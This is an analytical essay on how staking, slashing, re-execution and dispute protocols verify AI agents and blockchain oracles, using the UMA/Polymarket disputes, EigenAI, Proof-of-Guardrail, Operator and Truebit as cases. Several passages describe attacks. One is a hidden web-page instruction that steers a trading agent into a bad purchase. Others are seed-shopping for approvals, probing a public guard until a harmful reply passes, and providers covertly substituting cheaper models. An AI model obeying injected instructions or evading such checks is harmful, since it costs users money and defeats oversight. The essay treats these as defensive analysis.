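Some designs have many nodes that judge in nearly the same way. In Chainlink's *Sentinel*, a demonstration project on a test network, several nodes each ask an OpenAI model to score the risk of an agent's proposed trade. The nodes must all report the same score, and a contract then blocks or allows the trade. Requiring agreement protects against a dishonest node inventing a score, but not against a mistake in the model they all consult.

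### How UMA settles a question

UMA, a protocol that settles questions of fact for other blockchain services, is an example of staked voting where large sums depend on the result. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares in the outcomes of future events. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

UMA starts with an optimistic check. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which for Polymarket was $750 in March 2025. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within a period of two hours to two days, and about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. A dispute can go to a vote of people who have staked UMA's token, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later so nobody can copy the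 others. Voters who get it "wrong" lose some of their stake.

A vote counts as wrong here if it differs from the winning side. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that in such a system the vote defines the correct answer, so there is no independent check on a manipulated vote. UMA relies on a less direct deterrent. A corrupt vote should lower the value of UMA's token, which hurts the large holders who could corrupt the vote. But Liu and colleagues note that this loss is not tied to what an attacker can gain in a particular market, and that it provides no money to compensate the victims.

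### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The market's trading volume was about $7 million. Volume counts every trade, so the amount that depended on the final answer was probably smaller.

No deal had been reached when somebody proposed "yes". The safeguard of letting anyone object worked, and others disputed the proposal, but the token holders then voted "yes". Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the market's implied probability of "yes" went from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Someone who had bought $9,000 of "yes" shares at 9 cents would have received $100,000.

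Many users blamed a single large holder. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relayed a report by the news service Wu Blockchain that one holder had allegedly used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, roughly 25% of the votes. If both numbers are right, voters cast about 20 million tokens in total. A quarter of the votes would not have been enough to win, so other holders must have voted "yes" too. Some may have believed that "yes" was right, while others may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid a penalty. *SoK* cites this market when it warns that people may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer.

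UMA's voting power is concentrated. When *SoK* was written, seven months after the dispute, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes, and the top 13 had more than 65%, enough to pass a result on their own. If a successful attack lowered the token's price, the next attack would be cheaper.

Polymarket conceded that the market had been settled too early and against its users' expectations. But it denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds, stood by UMA's voting process, and promised clearer rules. Web3 Is Going Just Great reported the episode under the headline *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

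A few months later UMA faced similar accusations over a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He had worn a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. UMA's voters voted "no". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the claims of manipulation. Public evidence showed that the event in the minerals market had not happened, but reasonable people could have voted either way on the suit, and slashing the minority would have punished them for a reasonable opinion about what counts as one.

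### What UMA changed

In August 2025 UMA introduced a Managed Optimistic Oracle for Polymarket, which limits who may propose an outcome but still lets anyone dispute one. The limit addresses a common cause of disputes, proposals made before the market is due to be settled. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned such proposals, as in the minerals case.

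A few addresses now make most proposals. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), one address made 66% of the 13,707 proposals in September 2025, and the top five made 85%. By November the shares had fallen to 45% and 71%. In each month from September to November, the first proposal matched the final result in at least 99.7% of settled cases. A proposal that nobody disputes becomes the final result automatically, so this figure mostly measures how rarely a proposal was overturned.

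Experienced proposers should make fewer premature proposals, so fewer disputes will reach a vote. But the change does not alter the voting process. In the minerals market, traders had already caught the bad proposal, but voters approved it.

Language models could also replace the voters. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to search only for information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and they counted its majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA on 89.6% of the questions, and the worst on 71.4%. The results suggest that a model could do much of the voters' work at far lower cost. But Wen and colleagues treated UMA's rulings as the correct answers, so they would have marked a model wrong for correctly answering "no" to a question like the minerals one.

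### Bribes that cost nothing

A large holder can swing a vote by buying tokens. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to swing one while spending almost nothing, which he called the P + epsilon attack. It works against any vote that pays people for being in the majority.

Suppose each voter earns P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. A smart contract can hold the money, so voters don't need to trust the attacker. With P at $10 and epsilon at $1, one voter's earnings look like this.

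| This voter's choice | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote true | $10 | $0 |
| Vote false, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote false, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting for the false answer, however the others vote. If everybody reasons this way, the false answer wins, and the attacker pays nothing because the bribe is due only if the false answer loses. Sealed ballots do not prevent this, because voters reveal their votes at the end and the contract can then check how each of them voted.

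Slashing makes the attack harder by increasing the money an attacker has to put at risk, but larger stakes don't increase what it spends when the attack succeeds. In the example of ten verifiers, seven must again approve the company's $50,000 swap. Each now earns $10 for being on the winning side and loses $20,000 for being on the losing side, so the attacker must promise $20,011 to each verifier that approves and loses. At most six can be in that position, because a seventh approval would put them on the winning side, so the contract needs to hold $120,066. If enough verifiers approve, the attacker gets all of it back and keeps the $5,000 profit on the swap.

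The attacker still risks losing money, however, because if exactly six verifiers accept, the attacker pays the full $120,066 and the swap still fails. Verifiers may also refuse the bribe because they are honest or want to protect their reputation or future fees. Buterin's argument shows that voters who care only about the payoffs in the table have no reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that real voters will accept. The complaint in the minerals market was about a large holder's votes, not bribes.

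### Appeals

The attack depends on the vote being final. If someone can appeal, the voters who approved a bad swap may win the vote and still lose their stake. *SoK* suggests drawing a larger panel and requiring a higher bond for each appeal, which makes the dispute more expensive to capture each time. Protocols for delegated tasks also use dispute panels. Larger panels do not remove the problem if they also reward voting with the majority, because the attacker can deposit more money and make the new panel the same promise.

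Liu and colleagues instead propose a trusted reviewer outside the vote. Anyone who thinks a vote went wrong can post a bond and ask for a review. If the reviewer agrees, the voters responsible lose their stake, which is used to compensate the people they harmed. This changes a selfish voter's choice only if the reviewer is reliable. Suppose again that the winning side earns $10 and the losing side loses $20,000, and that a review reverses who wins and who loses. A verifier who expects the others to approve a bad swap is then financially better off rejecting it only if a review is more likely than not to overturn the result.

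Their protocol also refuses to settle a market unless the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. Newton's documented procedure does not include this comparison. Voters also need to be paid enough to check the evidence, and some questions take more work than others. In a simulation with historical data from Polymarket and UMA, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets the protocol accepted, under the researchers' middle assumption about costs. When they assumed high costs, the figure stayed below $500.

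A $120 reward is small for a market worth millions, but it would be a heavy charge on a $50,000 swap and prohibitive on a $50 payment. The design also brings back a trusted party, the reviewer. The reviewer handles only contested votes, so it has far less to do than an ordinary approver would, but whoever controls it makes the final decision on who gets slashed.

### Forking the token

Eigen Labs has proposed a way to punish a lying majority without a trusted reviewer. Under the design in its 2024 white paper on EIGEN, the company's own token, anyone who believes that most stakers have lied can create a new version of the token, called a fork. The challenger must put up money, which discourages frivolous forks. The fork removes the accused stakers' holdings and keeps everyone else's. Exchanges, services and users then decide which version to accept. If they choose the new one, the accused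 stakers are left with tokens that nobody wants. People who hold EIGEN without staking it do not have to follow each dispute, because they can claim the new version later.

A credible threat of forking protects against the P + epsilon attack, as a reliable appeal does. Voters who approve the false answer may win the vote but then lose their stake when users leave for the fork. The attacker would have to compensate them for that loss, so the bribe would no longer be free.

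The threat is credible only for faults that almost everyone can recognise from outside, which Eigen Labs calls intersubjective. The minerals market might have qualified, since anyone could read the news and see that there was no deal. The suit market would probably have split users between two versions of the token. In the case of the agent that chose the wrong pool, outsiders would first have to learn what the user had asked for, and then be willing to abandon the existing token over a few dollars.

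Even when a fault is clear and expensive, the penalty applies only to stake held in EIGEN. Much of the stake on EigenLayer is ether, which Eigen Labs cannot fork.

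## EigenAI and slashing by re-execution

EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs that runs open-source language models, aims to guarantee that a model gives the same answer every time it receives the same request. Verifiers can then repeat a request, compare the outputs and slash the provider (the operator that runs the model) if they differ, for example because it has switched to a cheaper model. Re-execution can establish which model chose a pool for an agent, but people may never agree on whether that pool was the best choice.

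### Getting the same answer twice

Language models can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many threads, which can finish in a different order each run. The model uses these sums to score each possible next token (a word or part of one). If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that token.

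*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes this variation. Each request fixes the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version and the seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Custom code adds numbers in pairs in a fixed order, rather than letting threads add to a shared total as they finish. The same request then produces the same bytes.

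Researchers tested whether re-execution reproduces a model's outputs by running 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. All 10,000 runs matched, including the model's internal scores. The outputs still matched when the researchers varied the number of requests processed together by 20%, and when they ran other jobs on the same GPUs. But no outputs from the older A100 GPU matched those from the H100, so verifiers must use the same type of GPU as the provider.

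Even after ten thousand matches, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 if the runs were independent. During testing, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory had caused some mismatches, and they now require error-correcting memory. The remaining risk matters because a hardware error in an honest provider's machine looks the same as cheating.

Making a model's output reproducible increased its response time by about 1.8% in a test that processed eight requests together. But EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* describes a service that runs each request alone. Providers usually process requests together to save money, so the 1.8% probably leaves out much of the cost of reproducibility.

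### Light audits and full challenges

The provider encrypts each request and its output, stores them on EigenDA (Eigen Labs' data storage network), and signs a receipt containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each. The result can be disputed during a challenge window, which makes this an optimistic check.

In a light audit, a customer or watchdog asks a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the request. This takes few enough resources to do routinely, but only a full challenge, filed on the blockchain, can lead to slashing. In a full challenge, the system draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by stake. Each member starts a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can prove which code it is running. The environment obtains the decryption key, repeats the request and compares its output with the provider's, byte for byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee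 report a match, the result stands. Otherwise the provider loses stake, some of which goes to the challenger and the verifiers.

The committee is necessary because a blockchain contract can't run a large language model. A single honest verifier can detect a false output but cannot slash the provider alone. Under the published rule, four of ten equal committee members can get an honest provider slashed by falsely reporting a mismatch, while seven must lie to protect a cheating one. Verifiers have a motive to report falsely because they share the slashed money. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake, and the trusted hardware should make lying harder.

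It is unclear how much of this is running. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* announced that EigenAI was live and described slashing as part of it. The overview describes a more limited service, available on request, in which customers can rerun their own requests. It lists re-execution by independent operators as a target for a later release and doesn't mention slashing. Alves and colleagues report no timings for light audits or full challenges.

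### Why a slashed provider may keep cheating

Alves and colleagues argue that cheating loses money if challenges are frequent enough, but they consider only a single decision. A provider may answer thousands of requests backed by the same stake. Shang and colleagues show that such a provider can profit from cheating even if it passes the test for a single decision.

In the earlier example, a $100,000 stake, an audit probability of 0.01 and a 20% slash are just enough to deter a gain of $200. If the provider can save exactly that much every round, the first failed audit cuts the stake to $80,000 and the expected penalty from $200 to $160 a round. The second cuts the penalty to $128, while the provider's saving stays at $200.

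Shang and colleagues add up gains over time using a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due next round. A round is one day, the interval at which the service settles payments and penalties. They calculate δ as (1 − the daily chance that the operator leaves) × (1 − the daily cost of keeping money locked up), so it mostly measures how likely the operator is to still be working with the service the next day.

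If the provider always cheats, each round multiplies its expected stake by 1 − cα. The expected penalty in round t, counting from zero, is therefore cαS(1 − cα)^t. Adding up all future rounds, with each discounted by another factor of δ, gives the advantage of always cheating over always being honest:

Δ/(1 − δ) − cαS/(1 − δ + δcα).

The first term is the total saving and the second is the total expected penalty. With δ = 0.95, the saving is $200/0.05 = $4,000 and the penalty is $200/0.0519, or about $3,854. Cheating therefore gains about $146. To remove this gain, the second term must be at least as large as the first, which means

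cαS ≥ Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ)).

Here the right-hand side is $207.60, so the expected first-round penalty must rise by 3.8%. If c and α stay the same, the provider must stake $103,800. The required increase grows quickly as providers become more likely to stay.

| Discount factor δ | Gain from always cheating with $100,000 staked | Stake needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $146 | $103,800 |
| 0.98 | $892 | $109,800 |
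| 0.99 | $3,306 | $119,800 |
| 0.995 | $11,388 | $139,800 |

Shang and colleagues use values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98, but their own estimates give a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. They estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day and that locked capital costs at most 0.02% a day. On those estimates, the stake would need to be 13% to 39% above the one-round minimum.

Expelling providers whose stake falls too low hardly helps. If the minimum is 10% of the original stake, the provider in the example can fail ten audits and stay. At one audit every 100 rounds, the eleventh would come after about three years.

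### How much the gap matters in practice

Shang and colleagues applied their result to EigenAI and two similar systems: VeriLLM, a research prototype, and Sertn, an EigenLayer service from the company Inference Labs. At δ = 0.95, they estimate that always cheating would raise a provider's income by 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn.

These estimates look too high. For a service like EigenAI, Shang and colleagues use an audit probability of 0.01 and a slash of 20%, and estimate that a cheaper model saves 15% to 40% of the fee. Their formula gives a gain of 0.9% if the saving is 25%, and only 1.5% if it is 40%.

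The estimates also assume that each provider stakes exactly the one-round minimum. With a saving of 25%, that minimum is 125 times the fee for one round, and the stricter condition raises it to about 130 times. Shang and colleagues report stakes from EigenLayer of 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee. If operators allocate that much to the service, cheating loses money by a wide margin. Sertn also tries to match stake to risk by assigning valuable tasks only to operators with enough stake to secure them, according to EigenCloud's *AI Beyond the Black Box*.

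The length of a round also matters. In the worked example, the provider has a 1% chance of an audit per day. If it instead answered 1,000 requests a day, each with a 1% chance of an audit, it would expect ten audits on the first day and would almost certainly lose at least $20,000 that day to save $200.

However, the basic model assumes that verifiers are honest and that audits are always correct. If half of the audits go to verifiers who collude with the provider or skip the work, the effective audit probability halves, and a $100,000 stake deters only cheating that saves up to $100 in a single round. The theorem is a good reason to stake more than the one-round minimum, but it doesn't show that cheating is profitable on the systems now in use.

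### Penalties that depend on past behaviour

The gap exists because these systems treat a provider that has failed five audits like a new one, except that the failed provider has less to lose. Shang and colleagues propose giving each provider a suspicion score and auditing those with higher scores more often. The score would combine unusual patterns in the provider's answers, changes in the speed or length of its replies, and disagreement with other providers on duplicate requests.

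They tested how visible cheating would be with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. In the first test, the promised model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the researchers replaced some of its answers with those of a cheaper model. When the substitute was a more compressed version of the same model, their fitted curve gave a signal of about 0.08 with 10% of answers replaced and 0.57 with all of them replaced. When the substitute was a model a third of the size, the signals were 0.16 and 0.83.

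The signal rose fastest at low rates of cheating in all nine pairs of models tested. The promised models had up to 14 billion parameters. Cheaper substitutes tended to give stronger signals, so the providers that save the most should be easiest to catch. However, the test prompts followed templates, and real requests vary more.

With the suggested settings, the audit probability is 0.01 plus half the suspicion score. For a provider that always used the compressed model, this probability would rise from 1% to about 30%. The slash would rise from about 20% for a first offence to 50% for a repeat offence. To stop providers from cheating and then leaving, the service would release their stake gradually over 200 rounds. With one-day rounds, that is 200 days, compared with EigenLayer's usual 14.

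In simulations with a starting slash of 10%, providers that cheated steadily at the most profitable rate gained 13.6% of honest income without the changes and 6.2% with them. For providers that cheated and then left, the changes cut the gain from 13.5% to 9.3%. With a starting slash of 20%, steady cheating still gained 2.9%, while cheating and leaving roughly broke even. At 30%, neither was profitable. These simulations audited at least 20% of rounds, far more than the 1% assumed for EigenAI, so they are weak evidence of what the changes would achieve there.

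Taking the whole stake after one failed audit would be simpler, and in the simulations it made every kind of cheating unprofitable. But an honest provider would lose its whole stake if an audit wrongly failed it. EigenAI's exact matching should make such errors rare, so it could reasonably slash more than a service whose audits have to allow for rounding differences.

### VeriLLM and payment before the audit

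In *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a verifier compares the model's internal values with the provider's and accepts small rounding differences, so that nodes with different hardware can check one another. Verifying is faster than generating the answer because a verifier who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens at once, whereas a model writes them one at a time.

With the chosen tolerances, the test caught 99.85% of cheating but also flagged 1.9% of honest runs. If every such error cost a provider its whole stake, an honest provider would have a 50% chance of losing it within about 36 audits. VeriLLM reduces this risk by having several verifiers vote and by letting the provider ask for a larger committee.

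In a test by Wang and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters took 1.37 seconds in total to write a 128-token answer to a 512-token prompt.

| Step | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 1,278 ms | 93.1% |
| Relaying and signing data | 46 ms | 3.4% |
| Verifiers' re-run | 33 ms | 2.4% |
| Recording results on the blockchain | 15 ms | 1.1% |

They also staged attacks and measured the time from the offence to the slash. That time averaged 1.2 seconds for an answer cut short, 1.7 for a compressed model, 2.4 for a forged answer and 2.8 for a verifier that skipped its work.

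These times come from ten machines on a local network with a private test blockchain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict is final only when the blockchain confirms it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and VeriLLM's verifiers must commit to their results and then reveal them, normally in separate blocks, so the 15 milliseconds would become at least 12 seconds on Ethereum.

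An agent trading ether may be able to use an answer that takes 1.3 seconds but not one that waits for a blockchain or a challenge window, so these services deliver answers before auditing them. In Shang and colleagues' model, the provider also gets paid on delivery, but a service could deliver the answer immediately and hold back only the fee.

Suppose the fee in the worked example is $800 a round, four times the saving. A provider that forfeited its fee whenever it failed an audit would lose another $8 a round on average. At δ = 0.95, those losses are worth $160 over time, more than the $146 it gains by cheating. At δ = 0.98, they are worth $400, less than half of the $892 gain, so the service would still need a larger stake.

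Random audits also made sense because proving every answer cryptographically was too slow. Alves and colleagues wrote that a proof for a single pass through a large model took minutes to hours. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has since introduced a faster system, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) gives a speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 128-token answer would take a little over a second. A customer who receives a proof with every answer doesn't need a stake to deter the provider from switching models.

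### A correct run and a safe decision

EigenCloud's *How FereAI Uses EigenAI’s Determinism to Make Trading Agents Reliable and Verifiable* promises that, with EigenAI, nobody will tamper with a trading agent's prompts, its model or the model's responses. Even if that promise is kept, the company in the earlier example could still lose its $50,000.

Suppose the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to buy a worthless token. The page becomes part of the prompt, and the model recommends the purchase. Every verifier that repeats the request gets the same recommendation, byte for byte. The provider keeps its stake, as it should, because it ran the right model on the prompt it received. Re-execution clears the provider and helps the company trace the mistake to the web page, but it doesn't stop the trade.

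False data causes the same problem. An EigenAI request can include a hash of the documents and tool results that the agent used, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't show that the data was accurate. Alves and colleagues also list signed records of an agent's calls to outside services as future work.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the seed. EigenAI lets users choose it, and when a model could either approve or reject a trade, the seed may determine which it does. The developer could try seeds until the model approves, then submit only that request. Every re-run would produce the same approval. A service that uses a model to approve actions should therefore set the seed itself, in a way the developer can't predict.

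EigenCloud suggests that reproducible AI judges could settle questions like the one about Zelenskyy's suit. Such a judge would give the same answer each time people re-ran it, which would remove one cause of complaint, but that answer could still be wrong.

### Proving that a guard ran

Developers can also use trusted hardware to prove that they ran a safety check, without putting up a stake. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system for agents that run on a developer's server (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The safety check is a guardrail, or guard, a program that examines an agent's inputs, tool calls and replies and can block them. Developers may claim to use one but skip it to save money.

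In Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer loads a public program containing the guard into a trusted execution environment. The hardware records a hash of that program, and the developer then adds the private agent. All the agent's exchanges with its language model must pass through the guard. When a user asks for proof, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the reply. The user can check these hashes against the public code and the reply they received, without seeing the agent's private instructions.

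The researchers tested the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guard's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100, and the user's check detected every change.

| Step | Ordinary server | Trusted hardware | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content guard | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Reply to a content-test prompt | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
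| Fact-checking guard | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Reply to a fact-test prompt | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues give the average increase as 34%, although these four figures average 30%. Signing the statement takes about another 0.1 seconds. A reply with one content check and a signed statement therefore takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The server they used costs 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise be enough, but still only $0.19 an hour.

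This is a blocking check that covers every reply passing through the program, so it doesn't depend on random audits or on the developer's fear of losing money. But if the guard makes a mistake, there is no stake to compensate the victim. EigenCloud also began with trusted hardware for EigenCompute, its service for running agents' code, and plans to offer stake-backed security later.

Users have to trust both the hardware and the company that operates it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to AI providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only on trusted hardware. The test looked for leaked prompts, not skipped guards, but it suggests that running models on such hardware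 doesn't settle whether users can trust a provider.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the content guard was a language model that the program called remotely through OpenRouter. The signed statement shows that the program called that service and applied the answer, but not which model produced the answer. EigenAI and FlashProve address that problem.

Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise their system as proof of safety. The content guard caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Because the guard's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful replies against it until one gets through. In their example, a financial news agent gives users false advice while showing them a valid proof that the guard ran.

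## The Operator protocol and challenges after the fact

A proof that a guard ran doesn't show that the agent's financial advice was sound, so somebody still has to examine the advice. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol that leaves this to anyone willing to bet money that a result is wrong. (The name has no connection with the operators who run nodes on EigenLayer.)

### A bond behind every result

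A client publishes a task, specifying the goal, data and permitted methods. Agents that want the job post a bond, and the protocol selects one of them as the solver. The solver submits a result with supporting evidence, which opens a challenge window. If nobody challenges it in time, the result becomes final and the solver gets its bond back.

To object, a challenger posts a bond and presents evidence of an error. The protocol then picks one or more verifiers to act as judges, and they rule for the solver or the challenger. If the challenger wins, the solver loses its bond and the challenger collects a reward. The ruling has its own challenge window, during which anyone who thinks the verifiers were wrong can stake against it. A new set of verifiers then hears the case, and if they overrule the first set, the first set loses stake. This continues until a ruling's window closes without a challenge.

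Shi and Joo suggest using the protocol for audits of smart contracts. Suppose the company hires an agent to audit the contract that holds its $50,000. The agent posts a $1,000 bond and reports that the contract is safe. A security researcher could check the report for $100 and thinks it has a 20% chance of being wrong. By checking, the researcher expects to gain 0.2 × $1,000 − $100 = $100. In general, checking pays if

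B > F / P,

where B is the bond, F is the cost of showing that the result is wrong, and P is the estimated probability that it contains an error. Here the bond has to exceed $500.

Shi and Joo argue that honesty is a Nash equilibrium when solvers, challengers and verifiers all face this condition, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to switch strategy. They assume that everyone maximises expected profit and that somebody can demonstrate any error at a finite cost. They would therefore restrict the protocol to tasks whose errors people can realistically demonstrate, and choose verifiers different enough that they don't all miss the same errors.

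One weakness is that the condition compares the bond with the challenger's cost, not with what the solver gains by cheating. Losing $1,000 won't deter the auditor from omitting a bug that lets an accomplice take the $50,000 as soon as the company relies on the report. Another is that P has to be high enough to attract challengers, but honest solvers make P low. If only one report in 100,000 is wrong, the bond has to exceed $10 million.

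Shi and Joo acknowledge part of this problem. Challengers may see almost no chance of an error in obscure tasks, they note, so they suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless of profit. They also expect the protocol to work better as AI makes errors cheaper to find. Cheaper checking would lower the required bond, although it would rise if solvers became more reliable.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes a framework with similar mechanisms for how agents should hand tasks to one another. In this framework, an agent that accepts a task puts a stake into escrow before it starts. The result stands unless the client challenges it within a dispute period by posting a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and a contract then releases or slashes the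 stake. An error that surfaces after the dispute period still damages the agent's reputation.

In Tomašev and colleagues' design, the client challenges bad work, whereas Operator relies on strangers to do it. The client has a reason to check because bad work harms it, but clients often delegate work because they can't judge it themselves. If A hires B and B hires C, A also has to trust B's check of C's work. The design therefore makes B liable to A for the whole job and leaves B to recover its losses from C. Both designs are proposals, with no experiments showing how often anyone would challenge.

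### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose a check costs k and finding a fault pays R. If a fraction p of actions are faulty, checking earns pR − k on average, so it is profitable only when p is greater than k/R. With k = $0.05 and R = $50, the threshold is 0.1%, or one fault in a thousand actions. When faults are rarer than that, checkers lose money and stop. Cheating then becomes safer, and faults increase until checking is profitable again. Voluntary checking can therefore hold faults to about 0.1% but not eliminate them.

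*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyses this as a game. Its setting is optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum and treat the results as correct unless somebody disputes them. One party, the claimant, makes a claim that may be false, and another decides whether to check it. The claimant gains U from a false claim if nobody checks it. If the checker catches a false claim, the checker receives the claimant's deposit as the reward R.

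No pair of fixed strategies is stable, so both parties act at random. The checker checks a fraction q of claims, just enough to make cheating break even:

qR = (1 − q)U, which gives q = U/(R + U).

With k = $0.05 and U = $200, raising the reward has these effects.

| Reward R | Faulty actions | Actions checked | Faults that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.1% | 80% | 0.02% of actions |
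| $500 | 0.01% | 29% | 0.007% of actions |
| $5,000 | 0.001% | 4% | 0.001% of actions |

A larger reward reduces faults because cheaters risk a larger deposit, but it also leaves less for checkers to find, so they check less. Adding checkers doesn't reduce faults. If ten share the $50 reward, each checks about 15% of actions. Together they still check 80%, but the fault rate rises to 0.19%.

The average damage in this model is modest. If a successful cheat gains $50,000 and the reward is $50, about one action in a million ends in an uncaught theft, for an average loss of five cents per action, roughly the cost of a check. But each theft still costs one company $50,000, and real attackers may act before the odds settle at the levels the model assumes.

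Slashing careless checkers lowers the threshold. If a checker also loses L whenever it misses a fault, checking pays at any fault rate above k/(R + L). A $20,000 slash would lower the threshold to about one fault in 400,000. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) similarly finds that validators with little or no stake would rather answer blindly and risk the penalty than pay to check. But the slash happens only if somebody else finds the fault the checker missed, and that person faces the same dilemma. In Operator, the problem recurs in each new round of challenges.

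*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proved that no system of rewards and penalties can make honest work and honest checking a stable pair of fixed strategies if verifiers report only "pass" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. This is because, when all the work is honest, a verifier that passes everything without reading it files the same reports as a careful one and saves the cost of checking. A remedy has to change at least one of the three conditions.

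### Planting errors

One solution is to ensure there are always faults to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) took this approach in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, which describes Truebit, a market for computations too large to run on Ethereum. They reasoned that a flat fee for checking would also pay verifiers who don't check, and that a bounty for finding faults wouldn't attract verifiers who expect to find none. Truebit therefore forces solvers to submit a wrong answer in about one of every thousand tasks.

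The solver prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and publishes a hash of each. A random number then determines which answer the solver submits. The number depends on both the solver's secret and the next block of the blockchain, so verifiers can't predict it. A verifier who catches a planted error wins a jackpot, and the client still receives the correct answer. If a check costs five cents and one task in a thousand contains a planted error, a $50 jackpot covers the cost of checking even when nobody cheats.

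Clients fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. A task that costs $1 to compute would therefore cost the client between $6 and $51. The tax is high partly because it must attract at least one verifier to every task, and partly because claimants share the jackpot. Two claimants get half each and three get a quarter each, a rule that discourages one verifier from claiming under several names.

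Planted errors work only if they stay secret. The solver learns about an error before the verifiers do, and could tip off an accomplice. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the lure of the jackpots Truebit's "Achilles' heel", and much of their design is meant to protect the jackpots.

A service that checks agents could put fake swaps in the verifiers' queue and have its contract refuse to execute them. The fakes would need to resemble real attacks, because if they all sent money to blacklisted addresses, verifiers would soon learn to check only the blacklist. For judgement faults, whoever plants an error also has to be sure it is an error.

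### Assigning audits at random

Another remedy pays verifiers for checking whether or not they find a fault. In the protocol of Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, a randomly chosen node does a computation, and with probability p the network picks others to repeat it. If the results match, everyone gets paid. Otherwise, an arbitration process decides who was honest, and each dishonest node loses a penalty S. In their version for AI models, honesty is the only stable outcome if

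p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of running the model, R is the reward, and r is the share of nodes that can collude with one another.

With a cost of $0.05, a reward of $0.10, a penalty of $100 and a tenth of the nodes colluding, the network needs to audit only about one request in 1,800. But that rate is only enough to deter nodes that would cheat to save the cost of running the model. If a false answer is worth $5,000 to the node, then under Zhang and Wang's more general condition a $100 penalty is too small even when the network audits every request, because one audit in ten would go to an accomplice. The penalty would have to be at least $556.

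Zhang and Wang also assume that independent nodes' answers match only if both nodes did the work. This is reasonable for a long text from a reproducible model, but it fails when the answer is just "approve" or "reject", because two lazy verifiers who approve everything always match. The arbitrators also have to be right.

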